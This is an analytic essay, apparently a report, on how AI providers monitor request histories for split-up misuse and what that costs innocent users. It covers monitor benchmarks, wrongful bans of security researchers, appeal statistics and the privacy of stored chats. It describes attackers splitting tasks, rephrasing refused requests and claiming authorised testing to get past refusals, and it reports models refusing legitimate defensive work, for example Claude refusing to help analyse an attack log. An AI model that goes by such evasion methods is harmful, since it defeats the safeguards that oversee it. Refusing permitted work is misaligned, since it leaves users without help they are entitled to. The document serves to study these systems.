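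The instructions for the second language model include a warning that the policy "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work". They also describe repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse. Students working through the same hacking exercise from separate accounts could produce that pattern. The test wouldn't have counted refusals of those students as false positives, because its policy forbade such exercises. Brown and colleagues chose the policy to get realistic attack tasks and don't claim that providers should refuse the exercises.

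*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores accounts and assumes that a provider receives a stream of anonymous requests and can judge them only by their content. The system turns each request into two lists of numbers, one for its literal meaning and one for its likely purpose, and stores both with its decision.

The system first checks whether a new request has almost the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If it does, the system copies the earlier decision. Otherwise it compares the new request's likely purpose with those of all stored requests, and blocks the request if any of them is close enough. The second encoder, which represents purpose, was trained to place fragments of the same harmful task near each other and keep benign requests away from them.

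The copying step is meant to protect innocent users by allowing a common harmless question every time once it has been allowed before. But it can also repeat a mistake. After one wrongful block, the next person who asks nearly the same question is blocked too. The purpose check needs only one similar request in the store, which can come from anyone, including an innocent person whose request the system allowed. Sun and colleagues tried requiring two or three similar requests. With false positives held below 0.2%, recall fell from 0.77 with one match to 0.73 with two and 0.51 with three, so they settled for one.

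TwinGate's main result is a recall above 0.76 with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Recall is the share of harmful aims for which the system blocked at least one fragment, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign requests blocked. The share of users who run into a block can be much higher, because each user sends many requests. At a false-positive rate of exactly 0.2%, 63% of users would have at least one request blocked over 500 independent benign requests.

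On the same traffic, a monitor that checks a fixed window of past requests, based on Chen and colleagues' method, blocked more than 10% of benign requests. That method was meant for one user's session, so anonymous traffic from many people puts it at a disadvantage. This comparison therefore doesn't show that TwinGate would do better than that monitor on a service with reliable accounts.

### A retest with legitimate users who need the same help

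Bowen Sun of Johns Hopkins University led both the work on TwinGate and the August 2026 paper on the limits of history monitors. In the later paper, Sun and colleagues ran TwinGate and several other monitors on a harder test with matched benign requests. They adapted the cumulative and cross-account monitors to this test, but not the per-user buffer.

Sun and colleagues measured errors separately for matched benign requests and for ordinary traffic, which came mainly from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A monitor counted as usable only if it refused at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the ordinary ones. They set each monitor's threshold on one set of tasks and tested it on others, some from familiar task families and some from 11 families that were new to the monitors.

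| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded, familiar tasks | Matched benign requests refused, familiar tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unfamiliar tasks | Matched benign requests refused, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative | 97.64% | 0.641% | 2.54% | 64.73% |
| Direct comparison with known harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.377% | 48.60% | 19.04% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
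| Cross-account clustering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cumulative monitor stayed within both limits on familiar tasks but stopped almost no attacks. On unfamiliar tasks, it stopped nearly every attack, but only by refusing almost two-thirds of matched benign requests. At thresholds strict enough to meet the limits, TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked nothing, so they flagged no innocent users.

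The share of matched benign requests that the cumulative monitor refused rose a hundredfold between the two tests, even though its threshold stayed the same. A provider's pre-launch measurement of false positives could therefore become inaccurate once users bring new kinds of work.

A better threshold would have helped only a little. Sun and colleagues chose new thresholds after seeing the results on the unfamiliar tasks. When refusals were limited to at most 1% of matched benign requests, the best monitor still let 96.29% of attacks succeed. With a 10% limit, the best monitor let 60.25% succeed. No monitor stopped every attack without refusing at least 65.40% of the benign requests.

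The refusal rates for individual requests help explain this. On unfamiliar tasks, the cumulative monitor refused attackers' requests about 1.23 times as often as matched benign ones, so a refusal was very weak evidence that the sender was an attacker rather than someone with a legitimate need for the same help. The monitor still stopped nearly all attacks because an attack fails if one piece is missing. It refused roughly 79% of attackers' requests, so an attacker who needed two pieces would get both only about 4% of the time if the refusals were independent. The administrator who needed one of those pieces would usually be refused too.

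Attackers in the main test got only one attempt at each piece. Sun and colleagues also ran a version in which attackers could rephrase a refused request and try again under a new identity. With the largest number of matched benign requests, every attack succeeded within two attempts per piece against every monitor that met the limits.

The retest has weaknesses besides its reliance on synthetic tasks. It included only eleven unfamiliar families. Its monitors were adaptations that received only requests and account information, while some of the originals could also use answers or agent activity. The cumulative and clustering monitors used the same small language model as a judge because a larger one would have cost too much. A stronger judge might have done better, but even an idealised monitor with perfect information about what each request provided refused 25.49% of matched benign requests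 on the unfamiliar tasks when it kept one total for all users.

The test requests also had a flaw. Every matched benign request began with the same 162-character template, and the judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, so the text they saw almost always ended before the actual question. When Sun and colleagues removed the template, the cumulative monitor could tell the original attack requests from matched benign ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. The exact 64.73% figure is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that the monitor had little basis for telling the two groups apart.

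### How ordinary traffic hides the errors

A monitor can look accurate in a test because the benign requests are easy to classify. When Sun and colleagues assembled the benign traffic for TwinGate's original test, they removed anything its source had marked as potentially unsafe, then anything a safety classifier flagged. This kept harmful requests out of the benign set, but it probably also removed many legitimate questions about poisons, malware and explosives, which a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

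The false-positive rate below 0.2% was therefore measured on users whose requests don't look alarming. It didn't hold when Sun and colleagues retested TwinGate on WildChat traffic without this filtering. At settings that met the limit for matched benign requests but not the limit for ordinary traffic, TwinGate blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary requests. The filtering may explain only part of the difference, since the two tests also used different attack tasks.

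The measured success of a monitor also depends on the number of matched benign requests. In one version of the retest, with one matched benign request per attack request, the cumulative monitor cut attack success on unfamiliar tasks to about 40%. With more than eleven per attack request, no monitor that met both limits cut attack success below 99%. A benchmark with few or no legitimate users seeking the same help can make a monitor look effective when it would fail on a service where such users are common.

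Averages conceal the problem even when a test does include those users. On unfamiliar tasks, the cumulative monitor refused only 0.075% of ordinary requests, about one in 1,300. Sun and colleagues calculate a service's overall rate of wrongful refusals by weighting the two groups:

overall rate = (m × rate for matched benign requests) + ((1 − m) × rate for ordinary requests)

Here *m* is the share of benign traffic that consists of matched requests. The cumulative monitor's overall false-positive rate would be about 0.11% in the simulated mix where *m* was 0.061%, and about 0.72% if *m* were 1%. On a benchmark with no matched requests, it would be 0.075%.

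The monitor refused nearly two-thirds of matched benign requests, yet its overall false-positive rate was 0.11%. That is lower than TwinGate's reported rate and close to that of the hypothetical monitor at the start.

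## Researchers, students and professionals who look like attackers

Specialists whose work overlaps with an attacker's can attract suspicion just by doing their jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity that the company finds in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. A monitor usually has little of that context, and some habits of careful work make what it does have look more suspicious.

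### How ordinary work comes to resemble a split-up attack

The most basic similarity between legitimate users and attackers is that both ask many narrow technical questions in a row. People who program with a chatbot ask for one feature, test it, and then ask for the next. OpenAI's account of one malware developer, from the same series of reports, describes him working the same way. OpenAI did detect him, but it can't have been because of this habit, which he shared with most programmers.

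A legitimate user who thinks the model misunderstood her may rephrase a refused request, just as an attacker does to get around the safeguard. If a history monitor counts refused attempts as evidence of harmful intent, one mistaken refusal can lead to another, since the user's natural response to the first is to ask again.

Legitimate users also leave out context, often because their work requires it. A consultant may be barred from naming her client, and a scientist may not want to describe an unpublished result. Adding context helps only to a limited extent, because attackers also claim legitimate purposes. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder usually overcame the models' resistance by claiming to do authorised testing or research.

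A person who asks about tax and then about chemistry is probably not pursuing one plan. But a split-up attack can also jump between subjects, and Liao and colleagues' system looks for links across them.

When several people share an account, the monitor may treat their separate interests as one person's project. The users could explain that they share the account, but they might then lose it, since the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức notes that OpenAI can deactivate an account for improper sharing. Sometimes a stranger uses the account. The intruder in the Help Net Security report was running a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that had belonged to a software developer. If the copy still used the developer's login, the break-ins would have become part of his account history.

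### Three invented users

None of the following people exists. They are composites, and their purpose is to show how these habits combine.

The first is a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Her contract forbids her to name the client, so she tells the chatbot nothing about the job. On Monday she asks which flaws affect an old version of a server program. On Tuesday she asks how to confirm one of them without crashing the machine. On Wednesday the chatbot refuses a question, and she asks it again, adding that she has permission. On Friday she asks for help repairing the fault and explaining it to the client's directors. Friday's requests are the best evidence that she is a defender, but a monitor that reassesses her after every message may have flagged her on Wednesday. A week later she starts work for another client with different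 software, and her account now shows interest in two unrelated targets.

The second is a biology student revising for an exam on viruses, using an account shared by her laboratory group. Her questions go from general to specific because they follow her textbook. She doesn't know the technical terms yet, so she asks the same thing in three ways. Meanwhile, one labmate asks about growing cells and another asks how safety cabinets filter air. A stateless monitor might pass each question, but if they are all attributed to one person, they could suggest someone who is studying a virus, growing something and trying not to inhale it. Separate logins would prevent this mistake, but the student's own questions would still become steadily more specific.

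The third is a journalist writing about how extremist groups recruit teenagers. She asks the model to translate slogans, explain certain symbols, and describe how such groups have raised money. She also asks for a sample recruiting message, to show parents what to look for, and rewords the request when the model refuses. She doesn't mention the article because a former member has spoken to her on condition that nobody finds out.

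A long history might help the journalist more than the other two. If her account holds years of interview questions and half-finished articles, anyone who read it would soon guess her job. But a monitor like the one in the 2025 benchmark, which keeps only a user's most suspicious prompts, would probably leave out the articles.

### The ban on log4j

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher known on X as log4j. About two days earlier, according to the Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), log4j had published a series of posts about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse", without naming any activity, and included a button for appeals. log4j reported losing about $500 and some accumulated usage allowances.

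log4j said that they had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities, only to reverse engineer software on their own machine, which means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works. In Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, log4j blames a primitive classifier. That is a guess by the person banned. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* cautions that there is no evidence that work on televisions triggered the restrictions, and CafeF points out that log4j's post about the ban didn't mention the television at all.

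Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, gave the company's first public response on 26 October. He called such blocks "mostly accidental", blamed boundaries that are hard to draw, and said the company did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) quotes his reply and adds that OpenAI has not said how many accounts were affected.

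On 3 November log4j posted a screenshot of another email from OpenAI. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored access. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

If the screenshot is genuine, this is a confirmed false positive, which is rare in public because usually only the flagged person says the flag was wrong. It is still unknown whether a single request caused the ban. The account may have collected several flags before OpenAI closed it, because OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions had kept interrupting log4j's work. Those interruptions were part of the reason log4j had been buying hardware to run models at home for about two weeks before the ban.

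### What set off the other flags

Past flags affect how OpenAI's safeguards for Codex treat a user. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a classifier checks each conversation and sends suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. After repeated flags, all of the account's requests can go to GPT-5.2 until the user goes through OpenAI's verification programme or the restriction expires.

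Daniel Vaughan's later post, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), lists defensive tasks that have brought up a banner about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", such as reviewing how a program's passwords and keys are managed and assessing a known flaw in a component the program uses. The banner is good evidence that OpenAI counts flags, but not that any software read the conversations together and inferred a common purpose. A provider can count flags without doing that, and the count will be high for anyone whose job regularly sets off the classifier.

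OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that automated systems may mistake professional work for suspicious activity. OpenAI expects its measures to affect a very small portion of traffic.

Other cases look like reactions to the current request. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, was using Claude Code to check software he was developing. The work went smoothly until 31 October 2026, when Opus 5.5, then Anthropic's newest model, began refusing it. He switched to the older Opus 4.8 and carried on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026). A flag on his account would probably have affected Opus 4.8 too, so a change in the rules for Opus 5.5 is the more likely cause, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed one.

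The same is probably true of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, and when its staff tried to analyse the attack with Claude, the model refused many of their requests, apparently because it treated the logs of an attack as an attack. 凤凰网 reports that they moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. The requests contained real attack code, so the model could flag them without any user history.

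For the remaining cases, nobody outside the companies knows what the signal was. VPNLab mentions a Chinese-speaking user who lost a four-year-old account after trying a reverse-engineering tool with Codex, and a developer who received a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code. The developer's warning followed one identifiable task, which is weak evidence that the task itself triggered it. In February 2026, a paying customer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that Codex had moved them to GPT-5.2 without notice during a working day. They got their usual model back the next day, after verifying their identity.

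In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a PhD candidate who studies the security of language models says that academic prompts triggered an automated "Cyber Abuse" flag and that OpenAI deactivated the whole account. The candidate doesn't say whether one prompt or many triggered the flag.

Some of the autumn's complaints shouldn't count as false positives. Anthropic confirmed that it had told Claude Code not to recreate other people's games, so refusing such a request applies the policy as intended. One blocked user in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* had asked Claude to reverse engineer a product's activation, which people do both for research and to avoid paying. The article also collects complaints about refusals to analyse a Windows crash report and to review developers'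 own games for security flaws. If those reports are accurate, they are much more likely to be false positives, but the reporter could not establish what caused the refusals.

These complaints come almost entirely from programmers and security researchers, who can read error logs and tend to publish them. Biologists and journalists may have similar trouble that goes unreported. The cases show that providers wrongly restrict legitimate specialists, and that at least one provider increases the restriction as flags accumulate. None is a proven instance of a monitor inferring cumulative intent.

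### From a refusal to a police report

The mildest harm is a refusal. The user knows about it at once and can reword the question, look the answer up or try another model, as Walton did. A refusal does more harm when time is short, as when Claude refused to help Hugging Face's staff while they were investigating a break-in.

A weaker answer can be less disruptive because the work continues, but the user may not know she has received one. The customer in the *Ask HN* thread noticed only because the model had slowed down and felt different, and then found the other model's name in the logs. According to Vaughan's April post, Codex displayed a notice by then. Without a notice, a tester could rely on a poorer check of her client's software and tell the client the software was safe.

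Losing the account is a more serious harm, because it can take away past work as well as future answers. The PhD candidate reported losing access to more than two years of conversations, including research material and private medical matters, along with prepaid credit. Providers can limit this loss. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. Kiến Thức reports that repeated violations on Google's Gemini can in some cases affect a person's entire Google account.

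A mark on the account is harder to see. Anthropic lists repeated violations among its grounds for a ban, and OpenAI restricts whole Codex accounts because of repeated flags. An early mistaken flag can therefore give a later one more serious consequences, even if the user barely noticed the first. Restoring access doesn't necessarily remove the mark. OpenAI promised log4j uninterrupted use in its email but, as 凤凰网 describes it, didn't mention deleting the flag.

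The most serious possible outcome is a report to the police. None of the users in these cases mentions one, so the closest example is from before chatbots. In May 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, under the Terrorism Act. He had downloaded a version of an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research and sent it to a friend, Hicham Yezza, who worked at the university. Staff found the file on Yezza's computer, and the university called the police. Officers held both men for six days and released them without a terrorism charge. In 2011, Nottinghamshire Police paid Sabir £20,000 to settle his claim.

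Sabir's case is good evidence that a document can be ordinary material for a scholar of terrorism and look like evidence of a crime to somebody else. It also shows how much harm a mistaken referral can do, even when the police never charge anyone. And it counts against assuming that human review will clear the innocent quickly, since people made every decision and Sabir's teachers were on the same campus. But it is a single case, in which one document caused the alarm and no software inferred anything from a series of requests. It can't show how often an AI provider's flag would lead to an arrest, or whether the provider would contact the police over the journalist's questions.

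### Who can absorb a wrongful flag

log4j was better placed than most people to cope with a ban. They already had much of the equipment for running models at home, and bought three more machines after OpenAI closed the account. By their own estimate, CafeF reports, this makes sense only for someone who can spend $50,000 to $100,000 without hardship, and they hoped that nobody would borrow money to do it. Matt Brown, a penetration tester whom VPNLab quotes, is also buying hardware, because the large companies' rules change without warning. He has used an open model to find hidden commands in the monitor on his propane tank, so a smaller setup can be enough for some jobs, but it still takes money and skill.

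The hypothetical penetration tester would have some protection if she worked for a large firm. A colleague could run her query, the firm could pay for a second provider, and its legal department could send OpenAI proof of the contract. The firm could also help her get verified access, which gives wider permissions to users who have proved their role. If she worked alone, she could lose the contract because of an eleven-day ban.

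The student has fewer options. Her deadline is fixed, she may have no budget for another subscription, and her supervisor may not know that she uses a chatbot. Her record is also the most likely to look clumsy, because beginners ask basic questions about advanced subjects and reword them often. Someone writing in a second language would probably reword them even more. Nobody has published flag rates for students and professionals, so these claims are inferences from how such people work.

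Institutions don't always protect their members. The dev.to post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites recent reports of entire companies losing access to Claude. In that situation, a flag on the tester would also stop her colleagues' work, so they couldn't help her. A large employer is still more likely than a student to get an answer from the provider.

Some banned users also get more public attention than others. log4j's ban reached the technology press in several countries, and an OpenAI engineer publicly answered the wider complaints within three days. The campaign site No AI Lockout argues that a public post can force a platform to reconsider, whereas most users can only submit a form. The site has a cause to promote, and nobody can tell whether log4j's account would have been restored without the publicity, but the publicity probably made a difference.

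### Whether an appeal puts it right

A defender of monitoring could accept all this and reply that a wrongful flag is a minor inconvenience. Most flags lead to a refusal or a switch to a weaker model, and a person who loses an account can appeal. log4j got the account back, with an apology. Tom's Hardware mentions a Reddit user whose Claude account Anthropic reportedly suspended and then reinstated.

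Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's figures on appeals for the first half of 2026. An earlier edition of the same page gives the number of bans for the second half of 2025, and No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for that period. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) covers late 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
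|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The appeals process corrected tens of thousands of mistakes in 2026, but the last column can't be read as an error rate. The figures cover every kind of ban, including those for opening an account from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't say how many concerned cybersecurity or biology. A low success rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the reviews were cursory. The rise in 2026 could reflect less accurate bans, better reviews or a different mix of reasons for the bans.

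Few banned users appeal. Appeals equalled about 3.5% of bans in early 2026 and about 5% in early 2025, the latter calculated from figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of its bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably much too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The range is too wide to show whether appeals catch most of the errors.

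The only evidence on OpenAI's handling of appeals is anecdotal. CafeF found one user who said the company rejected an appeal in under an hour with a form letter, and another whose account was restored about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. Neither story is verified. The PhD candidate said a member of OpenAI's staff read the research logs and withdrew the warning, but the account stayed closed, apparently because an automated "final decision" was still in force. A support employee then took up the case on the forum, but the thread ends without an outcome.

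An appeal can't help a user who doesn't know that she received a weaker model. A two-word accusation is also hard to answer, and log4j, who didn't know which activity had prompted it, could only deny wrongdoing in general. Even when an appeal succeeds and the account is restored, the user has still gone eleven days without it.

So the reply is fair for an occasional refusal, which most users can get around in minutes. It is much weaker for a ban, and weakest for people with a fixed deadline and no employer to vouch for them. In the journalist's case, appealing might itself do harm, because the best proof of her purpose is in her notes, and sending them to the provider would break her promise to the former member.

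## What users lose when their histories are kept, linked and read

The journalist would at least know that the provider had refused her requests or closed her account. Most people whose histories a provider monitors are never flagged, so they get no sign of whatever they lose.

Suppose a woman's father is in hospital with pesticide poisoning. She asks a chatbot how the chemical affects the nerves, how long he will be in danger and what his treatment does. Some pesticides act on the body in a similar way to nerve agents, so a history monitor could count her questions as a sign of interest in chemical weapons. It gives her a moderate score, below the threshold for a flag. She gets good answers, her father recovers, and nobody at the company contacts her.

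### What each use of her record can cost

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that people use the word "privacy" for many separate problems, and he described sixteen of them. Several could affect this woman, depending on what the provider does with her conversation.

If the provider keeps a user's history but doesn't link or read it, the main problem is what Solove calls insecurity. A thief, a careless employee or a software fault could expose the record, and the user bears that risk for as long as the record exists.

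Linking her conversations lets the provider learn things she never told it in any single one. Her other conversations are about sick leave, a loan secured on the family farm and a quarrel with her brother. Each reveals little, but together they describe a family in trouble. Solove calls this aggregation, and it works much as a split-up attack does. If a payment card also attaches her name to the record, that creates a further problem, called identification.

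Profiling produces a score that she doesn't know about and can't correct, a problem Solove calls exclusion. A letter from the hospital would explain her questions, but nobody will ask for one because her score is below the threshold for action. The score stays in her record, where it could count against her if she later asks something else that looks suspicious.

If an employee reads the conversation, a stranger learns about her father's body and her own fear, which is close to what Solove calls exposure. Even if the employee sees at once that she is harmless, the conversation is no longer private.

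Disclosure outside the company is the hardest loss to reverse. The provider can delete its own copy of a user's history, but a police force that has received a copy doesn't have to follow the provider's deletion schedule.

These distinctions matter when a provider chooses safeguards. Strong encryption makes theft less likely but does nothing about a wrong score. Deleting the text after a month limits both theft and reading, but the score may remain. The taxonomy doesn't cover how serious each problem is or when it would be justified.

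In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that passing it on violates their privacy when doing so breaks those norms. Applying her theory means asking whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared.

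The woman sent a chatbot medical information about her father because she wanted to understand his illness. If a security analyst later reads her words as evidence about chemical weapons, the information has reached a different recipient under different conditions, which violates the norms of medicine.

A chatbot isn't a doctor, and the norms for talking to one are unsettled. Under the provider's terms of service, which allow safety checks, a user has no complaint about monitoring, but under a hospital's norms, nearly all monitoring of medical questions is suspect. Even so, doctors in many countries may break confidentiality to prevent serious harm to others. Applied to chatbots, that exception would let a provider look for signs of danger and act on strong evidence. It would do little to justify keeping a risk score based on weak evidence for years when the user's questions have an ordinary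 explanation.

She may have lost something even if only software handled her questions. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that machine processing of data can't in itself invade privacy, since a computer isn't a sentient being. His argument has some force for a check whose result the provider discards immediately. It is weaker for a stored score, which can contribute to a later refusal, and for stored text, which a person can open at any time until the provider deletes it.

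### What people tell chatbots

How much users lose depends partly on what their histories contain. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Sun and colleagues later used to represent ordinary traffic. An automated detector found identifying details in more than 70% of queries, although WildChat's curators had already tried to remove them. Almost 15% touched on sensitive matters that such detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

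Users often revealed these details while asking for something else. The detector found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. In other conversations, one person asked what a charge on a bank statement meant, another asked how much cannabis to put in a drink, and a third wrote about feeling lonely during their parents' divorce.

The 70% figure probably overstates the danger, because the detector counted organisations' names and couldn't distinguish real people from fictional characters. The sample may also be unusual. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations, which Mireshghallah and colleagues warn may have attracted users with sensitive or forbidden tasks. But people who wanted to keep something secret had a good reason to go elsewhere. The conversations are also from early versions of ChatGPT's models,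 so the exact rates may have changed.

A more recent study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), shows what software can extract from such material. It examines ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores short notes about a user to personalise later answers. The study gives no evidence that OpenAI uses the notes to look for misuse.

Eighty regular ChatGPT users obtained copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to researchers. The copies contained 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them. About 28% contained personal data as the law defines it, and 7% contained data in the categories it protects most strictly, such as health. About half recorded something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure when making career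 decisions.

Dash and colleagues used a language model to sort the notes, and its judgements about personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. Eighty heavy users also can't represent everyone who uses ChatGPT. But the study is good evidence that software can turn ordinary conversations into a compact description of a person, including details they never asked it to record. What users had told ChatGPT directly supported 84% of the notes. A safety profile would probably be less reliable, because it has to infer what someone intends from what they said.

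Users can view and delete their ChatGPT memories, but they normally can't do either with a safety score, which a provider has reasons to hide from attackers.

Dash and colleagues also trained freely available models to write similar notes, and the results were about 60% similar in meaning to ChatGPT's. When they applied these models to all queries instead of only those that had triggered a memory, the notes revealed even more sensitive information. So if a provider decides not to profile its users but keeps their conversations, it can still change its mind, and anyone else who later obtains the text can build the profile too.

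### How long three providers keep consumer chats

Consumer terms differ considerably between providers, and business customers have separate terms. The table is based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (as of November 2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (as of July 2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Record | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
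| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period |
| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Flagged chats | No period given | Up to 2 years | No separate period given; up to 3 years once reviewed |
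| Safety scores | No period given | Up to 7 years | No separate period given |

All three companies reserve the right to keep some data longer, for instance for security or when the law requires it. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it can keep the data for up to five more years, without their names or other direct identifiers. Anthropic introduced this option in 2025 and told existing users they had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude.

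Anthropic publishes the most specific terms for suspected misuse. If the woman deletes her conversation, Anthropic will normally erase it within 30 days. But if software has wrongly flagged it as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the score the software gave it for up to seven. Once the text is gone, nobody can reread it to check whether the score was fair.

OpenAI's page mentions security exceptions but doesn't say how long they last, so a similar calculation isn't possible. This doesn't show that OpenAI keeps flagged chats longer than Anthropic does.

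Google gives the clearest account of who reads chats. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of chats to improve the service and enforce its rules. Users can opt out of review meant to improve the service by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but Google may still have reviewers read their chats to protect itself, its users and the public. It asks people not to type anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

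Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company. This makes it harder for the reviewer to find out who wrote it, but it also means that the user can't delete that copy. Disconnecting the chat gives her little protection if she has typed her father's name and the hospital's, and judging by the WildChat study, people do type such details.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention pages are less clear about who reads users' conversations. A version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to analyse flagged conversations and train safety models on them, even if the user hadn't agreed to training. OpenAI's employees read at least some flagged conversations, as the Tumbler Ridge case later made public.

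These terms affect how much privacy users lose to monitoring itself. Many people keep years of conversations in their accounts because they want to reopen them, so a history monitor adds little retention. Their extra losses come from linkage, scores and the chance that somebody reads the record. For someone who deletes every chat or uses only temporary ones, retention can itself be a loss. OpenAI keeps temporary chats out of the user's history and doesn't train on them, but may hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety. That copy may be the only record of the chats that anyone could steal, read or demand.

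### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumers' deleted and temporary chats, although none of those consumers was a party to the case.

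The newspaper and the other publishers suing OpenAI wanted the logs because they believed that some people used ChatGPT to get around their paywalls, and that those people might be especially likely to delete the evidence. Courts routinely stop companies from destroying material that an opponent may need. If OpenAI had kept deleting chats, the publishers might never have been able to test their claim.

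OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. It also had an interest in keeping evidence from the people suing it, but the order affected users regardless. Someone who, in June 2025, deleted a conversation about a divorce would have expected it to disappear by the end of July, but OpenAI had to keep it for a lawsuit about newspaper articles. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change their control over whether it trained models on their chats. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

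This was what Solove calls secondary use, the use of information for a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Removing those details reduces the danger considerably, but the WildChat study found many of them in conversations that had already been through such a process.

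There is no public evidence that these chats leaked or that anyone used them against a particular user. But the case shows that a provider can't guarantee a short retention period, because a court can extend it. A monitor that keeps only a count of requests leaves much less for a court to preserve than one that keeps the text for 30 days.

### The account in Tumbler Ridge

Critics sometimes blame a provider for sharing too little. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't call the police.

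On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after hearing of the attack. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the reports that disclosed the earlier ban.

OpenAI said it reported users only when their activity indicated an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account hadn't seemed to meet that standard. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company said it tried not to be overzealous because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

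Many Canadians found this inadequate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California over this failure (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and no court has yet decided whether a report would have prevented the attack.

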